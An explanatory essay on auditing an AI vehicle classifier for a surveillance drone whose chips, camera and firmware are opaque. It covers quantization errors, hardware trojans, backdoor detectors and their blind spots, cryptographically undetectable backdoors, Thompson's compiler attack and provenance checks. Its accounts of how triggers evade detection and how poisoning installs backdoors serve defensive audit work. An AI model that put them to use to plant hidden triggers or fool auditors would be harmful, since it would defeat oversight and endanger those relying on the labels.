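# Auditing an AI classifier that runs on hardware with undisclosed capabilities or dependencies

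## What an AI classifier depends on, and what an audit of it claims

An AI classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Examples include spam filters and software that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture". The model's structure, which is a sequence of arithmetic steps, and its weights, which are the learned numbers used in those steps, define what it computes. Both can be stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computer, feed it test inputs and count the mistakes.

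In the field, the model runs on different hardware, such as a drone or border camera with its own sensor, memory and chips. The companies that sell those parts often do not disclose how they work inside. An auditor, who examines the system and signs a statement about it, may therefore know the model thoroughly but know very little about the hardware. This problem is most serious for armed forces, because an enemy has a reason to tamper with their equipment and a wrong label can send a weapon to the wrong target.

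An audit team at a defence ministry might have to decide what it can say about a surveillance drone that photographs roads and labels each vehicle military or civilian. A defence contractor trained the classifier and assembled the drone. It bought the camera from one company and the accelerator, a chip that does a model's arithmetic quickly, from another. The firmware, low-level software stored on a device to start and control its hardware, came from the vendor of the circuit board.

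This drone is invented, but real drones commonly combine parts from several countries. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) describes the V2U, a Russian strike drone that uses AI to search for and select targets. Its computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin module from the American company Nvidia. UNITED24 Media also listed a Japanese Sony image sensor and a Chinese motor, satellite-navigation module and solid-state drive. *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026) reports that Ukraine's own drone makers also depend heavily on Chinese technology. Organisations under less pressure don't necessarily know what they have bought either. In a survey for Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain,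 though the survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations.

### From the sensor to the label

Light from a truck on the road passes through the lens and falls on the image sensor, which turns it into a grid of numbers. The camera company supplies the lens and sensor, and may have bought the sensor from a specialist. The audit team gets a datasheet and some sample pictures.

Those pictures already differ from what the sensor measured, because an image signal processor has filled in missing colours, corrected for the lens and removed noise, and the camera has probably compressed the result. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, point out that phone vendors typically give no access to the raw data before this processing, and that phones of the same model reportedly contain different processors. To test the effect of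 the processing, they used two desktop programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, as stand-ins, since no phone exposed its full processing chain. They converted the same raw photographs with each program and gave both versions to one classifier with fixed weights. On about 14% of the photographs, the classifier was right about one version and wrong about the other. When they changed only the compression format, the same classifier was right about one version and wrong about another on almost 10%.

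The next dependency is the compiled model, which differs slightly from the model the contractor trained. Training usually happens on large computers that store each weight as a 32-bit number. To fit the model on the drone's accelerator, the contractor runs it through the chip vendor's compiler, which rearranges the operations and often rounds the weights to 8-bit integers, a step called quantization. With a shared scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.4937 becomes the integer 49, which the chip treats as 0.49. The audit team normally receives the original file and its documentation. It may not receive the compiled version, which is a block of machine-specific code.

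Preparing a model for the hardware it will run on can change its behavior unintentionally. *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026) notes that a vendor's recommended recipe can alter both the final executable model and which operations run on the accelerator. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), a ship detector's average precision, a summary score with a maximum of 100%, fell from 86% to 81% after quantization and deployment on an embedded chip. One model in *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) still produced detections on a Jetson but lost 3.24 points, which the researchers attributed to a bug in porting the operation that aligns two images, not to numerical precision. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), an 8-bit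 export of a working detector still drew boxes, but its class scores were zero at all 8,400 positions, for reasons the researchers did not determine. An audit of the original file would have caught none of these problems. The sensible precaution is to compile each model on the hardware where it will run and then measure its accuracy again, as the researchers did in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026).

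When the drone powers up, firmware loads the compiled model into working memory, whose chips come from yet another manufacturer. During each frame, the accelerator fetches weights from this memory and may write intermediate results back. The audit team can inspect the file in storage but has no routine way to see which numbers are in memory during the calculation.

The accelerator then does the arithmetic, layer by layer. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, write each layer as

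H_l = f_l(W_l · H_{l−1})

where H_{l−1} is the output of the previous layer, W_l holds the weights of the current one, and f_l is a simple function that the chip applies to the weighted sums. The chip company supplies the accelerator, a part number and a manual. It does not normally supply the circuit layout.

The last layer produces a score for each label, and ordinary code turns the scores into an answer. The contractor wrote this code, and the audit team can read it. Suppose the code reports a military vehicle whenever that label's score exceeds 0.30. Whether this threshold works well depends on the steps before it. The quantized ship detector gave lower scores to three quarters of the vessels that both versions found, so it missed more of them at any given threshold. A threshold that suits the original model may likewise be too high for the one on the drone.

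### Capabilities, dependencies and backdoors

An undisclosed capability is something the hardware can do that its supplier has not told the buyer or auditor about. For example, the drone's camera might contact an outside internet address whenever it has a connection, even if the classifier works perfectly. According to Naval Technology, The Telegraph reported a similar case in August 2026, in which cameras on the Royal Navy's K3 Scout uncrewed boats had been sending "heartbeat" signals to an address in China. Such a signal confirms that a device is switched on and connected, and IET adds that it can also carry location information. *Spy cams on British Navy drones sent signals to China* (2026) reports that the boats' maker, Kraken, had bought the cameras from a third party that gave assurances about their security. The Ministry of Defence said it had found no evidence that its data or systems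 were compromised, and TWZ quotes Kraken saying something similar.

A system has an undisclosed dependency when its behaviour relies on a particular part, version or outside service and the audit file does not record that reliance. The drone's file might state that the classifier runs on the accelerator, even though the accelerator does not support two of the model's operations and the vendor's software passes them to the general-purpose processor without reporting it. Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, says engineering teams often discover this silent fallback late, and asks for a log that would reveal it. Muthu draws on vendor documentation and earlier research, not on new experiments. On the drone, a firmware update that changes the fallback can slow the classifier until it skips frames, and nothing in the audit file would explain why.

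Neither "capability" nor "dependency" implies malice. Every test flight uses the dependency, even if nobody notices, but a capability can go unused in all of them.

A backdoor is an idle capability that someone has hidden on purpose and that activates only when a chosen condition, the trigger, occurs. For the drone, the trigger could be a pattern on a truck's roof, a date or a type of chip, and the effect could be that the classifier outputs the label "civilian". The backdoor might be in the weights, the firmware or the circuitry. A backdoor in the circuitry is a hardware trojan, meaning a malicious change to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture. Clements and Lao, who demonstrated an early attack of this sort on a neural network, stress that a rare trigger lets the infected chip pass normal functional tests.

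### Where a chip can change on its way to the drone

The company whose name is on the accelerator did not make all of it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that most design houses no longer own state-of-the-art factories, so they send a digital layout to an outside foundry and have to trust the foundry to reproduce it exactly. Other companies are involved even earlier, through the software that turns a specification into a layout. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) traces these tools and finds that they contain third-party components of their own, such as equation solvers and file-reading libraries. The main points of entry are as follows.

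| Stage | Who has access | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip company's engineers | The logic itself, before any layout exists |
| Bought-in circuit blocks | Outside firms that license ready-made blocks | Undocumented functions inside a block |
| Design software | Toolmakers and their own suppliers | The design, as a tool translates it from one form to the next |
| Fabrication | The foundry and its mask makers | Individual transistors and wires |
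| Packaging | Assembly and test firms | The piece of silicon inside the package |
| Shipping | Distributors and carriers | The part, through substitution or reprogramming |
| Update | Vendors and repair depots | The firmware, at any time in the drone's service life |

The risks differ along this route. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which deals with microcontrollers, describes hardware trojans as most plausible during design or manufacturing. It associates firmware changes with programming, repair and refurbishment, where legitimate reprogramming can hide illegitimate changes.

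The stage at which a hidden circuit is added also affects how an inspector can detect it. The inspector would like to compare the chip with a golden reference, a design file or chip known to be unaltered. The original layout can serve as the reference if the foundry added the circuit, but not if the circuit came inside a purchased block, because the layout then already contains the circuit and will match the chip.

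### Four claims that an audit can make

"The classifier passed its audit" can mean at least four things:

1. These are the approved weights.
2. This model behaves well on these tests.
3. This device runs this model.
4. This device will behave well in use.

The first is the easiest to establish. The audit team computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and compares it with the one on record. Compilation complicates this slightly because quantization rewrites the weights. The file on the drone will therefore not match the approved one, and the team must either repeat the conversion or trust the contractor's account of it.

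For the second claim, the team needs good test images, preferably ones the contractor has never seen. US Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) calls for an independent test dataset that testers withhold from developers and that includes unfamiliar conditions. The manual also provides for model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use and measured performance. It tells testers to seek contract terms that give them the trained parameters and the software and hardware assurance documents. Its list of items to seek is open-ended but does not mention chip layouts or firmware source code.

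The third claim connects the model to the machine. One form of evidence for it is attestation, a signed statement by a device about which hardware, firmware and software it is running. The worry is that the signature comes from the equipment in question.

The fourth claim, the one a commander cares about, is a forecast. It covers performance under weather, wear, later updates and enemy attempts to make the drone fail, and the test images may not represent any of these. CSIAC (2025), a DoD information centre, presented slides on the department's guidebook for testing AI, which state that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. An auditor can support the fourth claim with evidence for the other three but cannot deduce it from them, because the approved model may run on the right device and still receive images from a camera that distorts colours in the heat.

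### The model and the deployed system

We can distinguish these claims with some notation. Let F(x) be the label that the mathematical model gives to the input x. Let F(x; h) be the label that the deployed system gives, where h is the hardware, including the firmware and compiled code that connect the model to it. h includes the camera if x is a real truck on a road, but not if x is a stored image that the team feeds straight into the drone's computer.

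Model-level inspection examines the model's weights, structure and behaviour on the auditor's own machines, and gives evidence about F(x). Those machines are hardware too, but the team chose them and can repeat the work on others. A system-level test runs the complete delivered device, with its own sensor, firmware and chip, and gives evidence about F(x; h). The DoD manual makes a similar distinction. Under the manual, evaluation of an AI model "may include" testing it as a standalone component, but evaluation of the integrated system is compulsory and must consider the effects of compressing or converting the model for another platform.

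Evidence about F(x) applies to F(x; h) to the extent that the two agree. Let d be the share of inputs on which they differ. The device's error rate can then differ from the model's by at most d, because wherever the labels agree, both are right or both are wrong. If the model errs on 3% of images and d is 1%, the device errs on between 2% and 4%. An auditor can't determine d from the model file alone, because d depends on the device.

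Comparing accuracy scores does not reveal d either. Cidon and colleagues used five phones to photograph the same pictures on a computer screen in a darkened room, then ran one fixed model on the 68,125 photographs. Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but on 14–17% of the images at least one phone led to a right answer and another to a wrong one. Most of this divergence came from image processing and compression, and almost all of it disappeared when the researchers gave phones identical image files. Rounding differences between chips can still matter in other settings.

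Those phones had no backdoor. With a backdoor, d can be tiny and still matter a great deal. If the trigger appears in one image out of a million, a random test set of 10,000 images has roughly a 1% chance of containing it, so the team would almost certainly measure no difference between F(x) and F(x; h). But the enemy, who knows the pattern, can paint it on every truck in a convoy, so an average over test images is weak evidence of how the classifier will behave on inputs an adversary chooses.

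There are three competing positions on what the auditor should do about h. The first is to test both the model and the complete drone that the contractor delivers, and judge the system by its behaviour. The second is to establish provenance, the documented record of who designed, made, handled and updated each component, on the grounds that no feasible set of tests can rule out a dormant trigger. The third is to leave the hardware opaque and check its results by recomputation, which means running the same input through the same model on independent hardware and comparing the answers.

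## The case for testing the model and the delivered system

Flying the drone over a test range and recording how it labels trucks gives the most direct evidence of how it will label them later. Such a flight measures F(x; h) itself. The audit team can count mistakes without knowing which component caused them. It needs only a working drone and people who know the right answers, not the chip company's layout or the vendor's source code.

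Tests also catch accidental faults. The detector whose class scores were all zero after an 8-bit export would have failed its first test flight, and so would a sabotaged chip with the same effect. Even a perfect inspection of the drone's circuits could miss a badly chosen threshold or a lens that fogs in the cold. If ordinary faults are much more common than sabotage, as seems likely, a team with limited money should spend most of it on testing, which can find both.

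Altering a chip is seldom the cheapest way to attack an AI system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists five places to attack one: the learned model, the data, the software infrastructure, the run-time environment and the hardware. Several of its examples need no access to a factory. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a public repository, in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a package to Python's public package index called "torchtriton", the name of a genuine component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The standard installer gave the fake priority over the genuine package, and the fake collected usernames and private files.

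Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor directly. In one demonstration that Smith and Ingram describe, a classifier trained on doctored pictures read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. An auditor who considered only the foundry would miss such a backdoor. The argument from cost has a limit, though, because an enemy who expects a thorough inspection of the model has more reason to pay for an attack on the chip.

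### What each level of access can show

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit images and read the labels or scores | Accuracy, and tolerance of fog, blur and simple tampering |
| Weights and activations | Follow the calculation inside the model and compute which small changes to an image would alter the label | Signs of a backdoor in the model |
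| System-level tests on production units | Put real scenes in front of the camera, or stored images into the drone's computer | The joint behaviour of model, camera, firmware and chip |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes for a particular input. Access to them makes the search for a trigger far more efficient, because the team can calculate which pixels push the label towards "civilian" instead of guessing.

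In a system-level test, the team can no longer look inside the model and can only submit inputs and read labels. Each input may require a physical scene, such as a truck parked in a field. But the test also covers the hardware, and *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a complete device can give wrong labels where the model alone would not. The team should choose units at random from the production line, because a prototype that the contractor prepared for the audit may contain a different version of the accelerator.

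The two kinds of access are more useful together. If the drone's computer accepts stored images, the team can run the same images through it and through the model on the team's own machines, then count the disagreements to estimate d, the share of inputs on which model and device differ. DoD Manual 5000.101 lists this sort of comparison, as "differential testing", among the methods available to DoD's testers.

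### How much an error-free test proves

Suppose the drone labels 3,000 vehicles and gets every one right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.1%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 tests without an error. Real classifiers make errors, and the calculation then gives a range. With 60 errors in 3,000 tests, the measured error rate is 2% and the true rate is probably between about 1.5% and 2.6%.

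These figures hold only for inputs like those tested. If 30 of the 3,000 vehicles stood in snow, the bound for snow is 9.5%, because only those 30 tests count toward it. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and 3,000 consecutive frames of one convoy are closer to a single test than to 3,000. It gives no bound for inputs that an enemy designs.

The team could not try every possible trigger in a reasonable time. If the trigger is a 64-bit value, such as the exact brightness of eight pixels in a greyscale image, there are 2^64 possibilities, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. On the drone itself, which processes 30 frames a second, testing all 32-bit values would still take four and a half years.

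A trigger painted on a truck is easier to find than one delivered digitally. The painted trigger has to work from different heights, in shade, and after the camera has altered the colours, so many different pixel values must activate it. A searcher can exploit that tolerance. An attacker who can deliver the trigger digitally, for example in a radio message that reaches the firmware, can require one exact value.

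### What backdoor detectors look for

Since nobody can try every trigger, detectors look for traces that a trigger leaves in the model. Some try to reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes it, searches for the smallest change to an image that will produce each label. In a model without a backdoor, these changes should be roughly similar in size. If one label needs only a tiny patch, that patch is probably a trigger. The method has little to compare when a classifier has only two labels, like the drone's.

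Another family of methods focuses on neurons, the network's individual computing units. Fine-pruning removes weights that stay inactive on clean images, on the hypothesis that a backdoor is concentrated there, then briefly retrains the model to restore its accuracy. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) instead looks for an abnormally strong path of activations through the network. In a test on software that detects network intrusions, this method found and removed a backdoor without harming normal performance. The paper claims the pattern only for tabular data, so a team with an image classifier can't assume it will appear.

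Other detectors examine inputs while the system is running. *STRIP* needs only to query the classifier, and it blends each incoming image with other images. Blending soon changes the label of an ordinary image, but a strong trigger keeps the label the same, and the detector then raises an alarm.

All these methods work best on compact, visible triggers like the yellow square. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that triggers spread thinly across the whole picture are substantially harder to find. In tests against several detectors, *IU* (2026), an attack with an imperceptible trigger, became undetectable when only 0.16% of the training data, or one image in 625, was poisoned. It also remained largely effective after three standard removal methods, including fine-pruning. A clean result from a detector is therefore evidence only against the triggers that detector can find, and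 a careful audit statement would name those triggers.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) observes that a training run which installs a trigger rule from labelled examples has learned the rule from those examples. In principle, a defender who knows the training procedure, has the full weights and holds as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

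The result depends on having triggered images to learn from, which an auditor who has never seen the trigger lacks. Kaneko says that access to the weights does not by itself provide them. In practice, they come from red teams, who attack a system on the defender's behalf, or from investigations after an incident. The result will therefore probably help investigators more than auditors working before the first attack. It also covers only backdoors that enter through the labels of training data, and an attacker who trains the model can insert backdoors in other ways.

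### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors defeat every practical detector. In their setting, a client hires an untrusted company to train a classifier with two labels. The company delivers the classifier but secretly keeps a key that lets it flip the label of any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

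The company can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who can only query it. To do this, the company adds a component that checks digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The component treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer when the signature is valid. Finding an input that activates the backdoor is then as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. An auditor with the full model might well notice the extra component, because this construction does not disguise it.

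For auditors who do have the full model, the theorem is narrower. It applies to a type of network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The company draws the vectors gᵢ at random before training, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. An honest company draws each gᵢ from a bell-curve distribution, while a dishonest one uses a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which flips the label. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve and base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on them. The company can still run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, because it only has to corrupt the random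 numbers.

The theorem doesn't show that every modern network can hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note that both of the 2022 constructions for this case are limited to networks with one hidden layer. They add that in the cosine version, someone without the key can find misleading inputs at least as effective as those the key provides. Their own construction works for deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers preserve differences between inputs to a controlled degree. Its key also has a different effect, producing pairs of different images to which the network gives unusually similar outputs. A typical vision model doesn't meet these conditions because every layer is trained, but nobody has proved such a model safe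 either.

The result does not favour the rival approaches to hardware either. The backdoor is in the weights, so a perfect record of the chip's origin would not reveal it, and a second computer running the same model would reproduce the wrong label. A better remedy is for the client to supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and that the scheme suits a company that contributes only computing power. It is much harder to apply when the company also contributes expertise.

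### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A team that can't detect a backdoor might still be able to destroy it, but training the delivered model a little more isn't a generally reliable way to do so. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that anyone can convert a network into one that is a single layer deeper, gives identical answers and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method.

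Another idea is to classify many noisy copies of each image and average the answers. This neutralises triggers that change the image less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and a pattern that covers a truck's roof is already large. Raising the noise reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more reliable method for certain tasks, which it compares to washing one's hands because the method removes the effect of corruption without having to detect it. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender gets a trustworthy answer for a suspicious input x* by picking two random points on a line through x*, asking the model about both, and extending the straight line through the two answers to x*. Each point on its own is an ordinary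 random input, so an attacker can't have corrupted many of them without spoiling the accuracy that the client measured. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The method needs no labelled data or access to the weights.

The guarantee depends on the task, not on who built the model, which makes it attractive to an auditor. But it covers only tasks whose true answers follow simple rules, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. It also magnifies errors. For the basic linear method, an answer within δ requires a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs, where n is the number of values in the input. With 100,000 pixel values, that is δ divided by two million. No one has shown that "military vehicle" is a simple function of pixels, so the drone can't use this defence today.

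### What military rules ask testers and reviewers to examine

The main American policy on weapons that select targets is DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. It also calls for protection against tampering and includes enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of failure. But it covers hardware only in general terms. It gives testers no specific instructions about chips or firmware and refers to other DoD instructions for cybersecurity and technology protection.

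The 2023 text says that testing will "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons function as anticipated, whereas the earlier version said that testing would "ensure" it (Scharre, 2023). Given the statistics above, the weaker wording is more accurate.

Two provisions limit how the directive applies to the drone. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a surveillance drone. It also requires another senior review of an approved autonomous weapon when there are substantial differences in algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, but a new accelerator is not on that list. The directive separately requires appropriate testing of further changes after the initial operational tests. This would include a new accelerator, but the testers would handle it and would not have to inform the senior officials.

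DoD's Manual 5000.101 applies to AI-enabled systems whether or not they carry weapons. Testers must deploy the trained model to simulated environments, to the planned operational hardware and software, or to "another operational environment", so a programme could apparently satisfy this requirement without using the final chip. The manual also requires survivability tests to include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the classifier, and it requires test plans to name the measures that testers must repeat as the system acquires new sensors or data. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds continuous testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system in operation and intervening when it leaves its safe limits.

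American policy may change again. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions that determine which systems count as autonomous weapons.

Both engineers and lawyers review weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. For many other countries, including the United Kingdom, the duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no tests and does not mention components. The UK's Ministry of Defence also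 has internal rules for military AI, issued in 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936.

Hardware can still affect the conclusion of a legal review. Whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians depends partly on its classifier's error rate, which the lawyers get from the testers. If the testers measured that rate on a prototype with a different chip, the lawyers have reviewed a different system from the one that will be used.

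### How testers answer the trigger objection

Supporters of testing can concede that a dormant trigger may go undetected in every test. They therefore propose making triggers harder to use and limiting the damage when one works.

Realistic tests serve the first aim. The attacker needs a condition that never occurs during testing but that he can produce in the field, so each condition the team tests leaves him fewer to choose from. The team can fly the drone in bad weather, let a red team paint trucks, and set the clock past the end of the drone's service life to expose date-based triggers. An attacker who learns the test routine can design around it, so the team should vary the routine and keep part of it secret.

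Retesting covers changes made after the audit, such as new firmware or a new batch of cameras. The team can run the classifier on a fixed set of images before and after each change and examine every label that differs. This is easy to automate. It will catch an accidental loss of accuracy, but not an update that installs a well-hidden trigger.

The third measure restricts what the classifier may decide alone. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets and bring them to an operator's attention, but the operator chooses which ones to engage. This protects well against a false "military" label, provided that the operator has the time and the images to check it. It does much less against a false "civilian" label, because an operator who looks only at alerts never sees a truck that the backdoor has hidden. Reviewing a random sample of the "civilian" images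 helps a little. If operators check one in 100, and each truck in a convoy of 20 produces one image, they have about an 18% chance of seeing any of the trucks. A second sensor, such as radar, may do better if it doesn't share the compromised parts.

Even if the team does all of this, it will still miss some problems. It will almost certainly not find a trigger that requires an exact code, and checking the classifier's labels will not reveal a camera that contacts an outside address. The evidence also applies only to the version of the drone that the team tested. If a supplier moves production to another foundry and keeps the part number, the documentation for later drones will look the same, but they may contain an untested chip.

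## The case for establishing where the hardware came from

Suppose the ministry buys 500 of these drones and tests ten. If a distributor had put a substitute accelerator in 25 of them, a random sample of ten would miss all 25 about 60% of the time. The team needs to know where the hardware came from to extend its results to the other 490 drones.

Supporters of provenance also make the stronger claim that even the ten good results mean little until the team knows where the chips came from, because tests can miss a dormant trigger. The classic version of this argument is about software.

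### Thompson's compiler

In his prize lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that nobody could find by reading source code. He hid it in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run.

Ken Thompson first made the compiler recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password while translating it. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the change. So he added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into any new version of itself. He then compiled this version once, installed the result and deleted both changes from the source. Every compiler later built from the clean source contained the backdoor and passed it on.

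Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not create, however closely they read the source. He said the same attack would work in other programs that handle programs, and would be harder to find at lower levels. He wrote that a well-installed bug in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, "will be almost impossible to detect". He suggests in his subtitle that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, which is similar to the argument for establishing where hardware came from.

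According to *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi's notes on the lecture, Thompson confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally, and a colleague noticed the backdoor because the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

### How far the argument carries to chips

On the drone, the model file corresponds to Thompson's clean source code. The team can read every weight in it, but the chip vendor's compiler then translates the file, and the firmware and accelerator run the result. Tampering at any of these later steps leaves the file unchanged.

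The analogy is weaker for chips. A chip does not manufacture its successor, so a hidden circuit can't copy itself into the next generation as Thompson's backdoor did. Thompson also knew which program he wanted to corrupt, whereas a foundry making a general-purpose accelerator may not know which classifier will run on it, or that an armed force will buy it. Altering a chip in the factory also means altering a physical process that many people measure. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports the consensus of 27 experts, assembled by the US Air Force's chief scientist, that an adversary would find it extremely difficult to tamper with the fabrication of the most advanced chips without detection.

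In one respect, though, a chip is harder to check than a compiler. David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a way to detect Thompson's attack. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output bit for bit with the suspect version. Nobody can cheaply do the same with an accelerator. A second foundry would need a different layout for its own process, so the two chips would not match even if neither had been tampered with. The remaining option is to examine the chip itself, which is slow and often destroys it.

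Thompson showed that such an attack is possible, but not that it is likely. The claim that a model audit "means little" without provenance is also too strong, because the audit may find a backdoor in the weights that a record of the chip's origin wouldn't reveal.

### How provenance checks work

Buyers combine several kinds of check. An approved-supplier scheme examines a company's ownership, staff and procedures before anyone buys from it. A custody record tracks a part, usually by serial number, and lists everyone who held it between the factory and the drone.

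A unique device identity ties a chip to the record of where it came from. The maker stores a different secret key in each chip and keeps the matching public keys in a database. When a chip arrives, the audit team sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the team checks the signature with the public key from the database. A counterfeit with a copied label fails this check because it lacks the secret key.

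Signed firmware uses the same mathematics. The vendor computes a hash of the firmware file and signs it with a private key. The device holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and at power-up it rejects any file that fails the signature check. In verified boot, each start-up stage checks the next in this way.

A bill of materials lists the parts and their makers for hardware, the libraries for software, and details such as training data sources and known limitations for an AI model. When researchers find a flaw in one component, the ministry can use the list to work out which drones contain it.

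| Check | What it proves | What a dishonest insider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved supplier | The company met the standard when inspectors visited | Tamper with chips while holding a valid clearance |
| Custody record | Who signed for the part at each handover | Swap the part and keep the paperwork |
| Device identity | The chip holds a key that the maker registered | Register an altered chip, or copy keys into counterfeits |
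| Signed firmware | A holder of the key approved this exact file | Sign a malicious file |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier declares is inside | Omit a part, or give a genuine part number for an altered one |

An attacker may not need a dishonest insider. Plexal and GCSCC describe a 2020 attack in which hackers broke into SolarWinds, whose software many governments and corporations used, and put malicious code into an update. The update carried the company's genuine signature and gave the attackers access to thousands of networks.

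The checks work better together because an attacker then needs more accomplices. A distributor who swaps an accelerator can forge the custody record, but the substitute will fail the identity check unless someone with access to the chip company's keys helps. Similarly, if an engineer signs malicious firmware, the ministry can detect the mismatch by compiling the published source itself and comparing the hashes.

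### What the multinational guidance says about hardware

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) is the best-known government guidance on AI supply chains. Australia issued it alone in October 2025. Agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea joined for the March 2026 revision, according to the Directorate's list of changes.

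The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance devotes only a few paragraphs to hardware, and they barely changed between the two editions. According to the directorate, most risks to AI hardware resemble those to conventional systems, although accelerators add others through their drivers and firmware. It therefore advises organisations to treat AI hardware like any other technology. Its recommended measures include signed drivers and firmware, verified boot, logging and separate networks for managing the equipment.

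These measures would make it harder for an outsider to replace the drone's firmware, but they would not detect a circuit hidden in the accelerator. The guidance tells organisations to ensure that hardware is "free from malicious content", but doesn't explain how to establish this for a chip. It is more explicit about the limits of data signatures, which verify integrity only against the source and so do not reveal changes made before publication. The same limit applies to signatures on firmware.

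The 2026 edition tells organisations to require bills of materials for AI and software, or equivalent documents, whereas the original only described AI bills of materials as emerging. It does not call for a hardware bill of materials. The advice may also be hard to apply to small devices. Plexal and GCSCC say that devices such as smart sensors often lack secure firmware, patches or live monitoring because they have little storage, computing capacity or power.

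### From trusted factories to evidence about chips

The United States has tried to control the origin of its military chips for more than twenty years. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) dates the Trusted Foundry programme to 2004, when DoD and the National Security Agency set it up. They later gave IBM a ten-year contract as the sole provider of secure foundry services. By 2007 the programme also accredited firms that design, package and test chips. In 2012 DoD made trusted foundries mandatory for custom chips.

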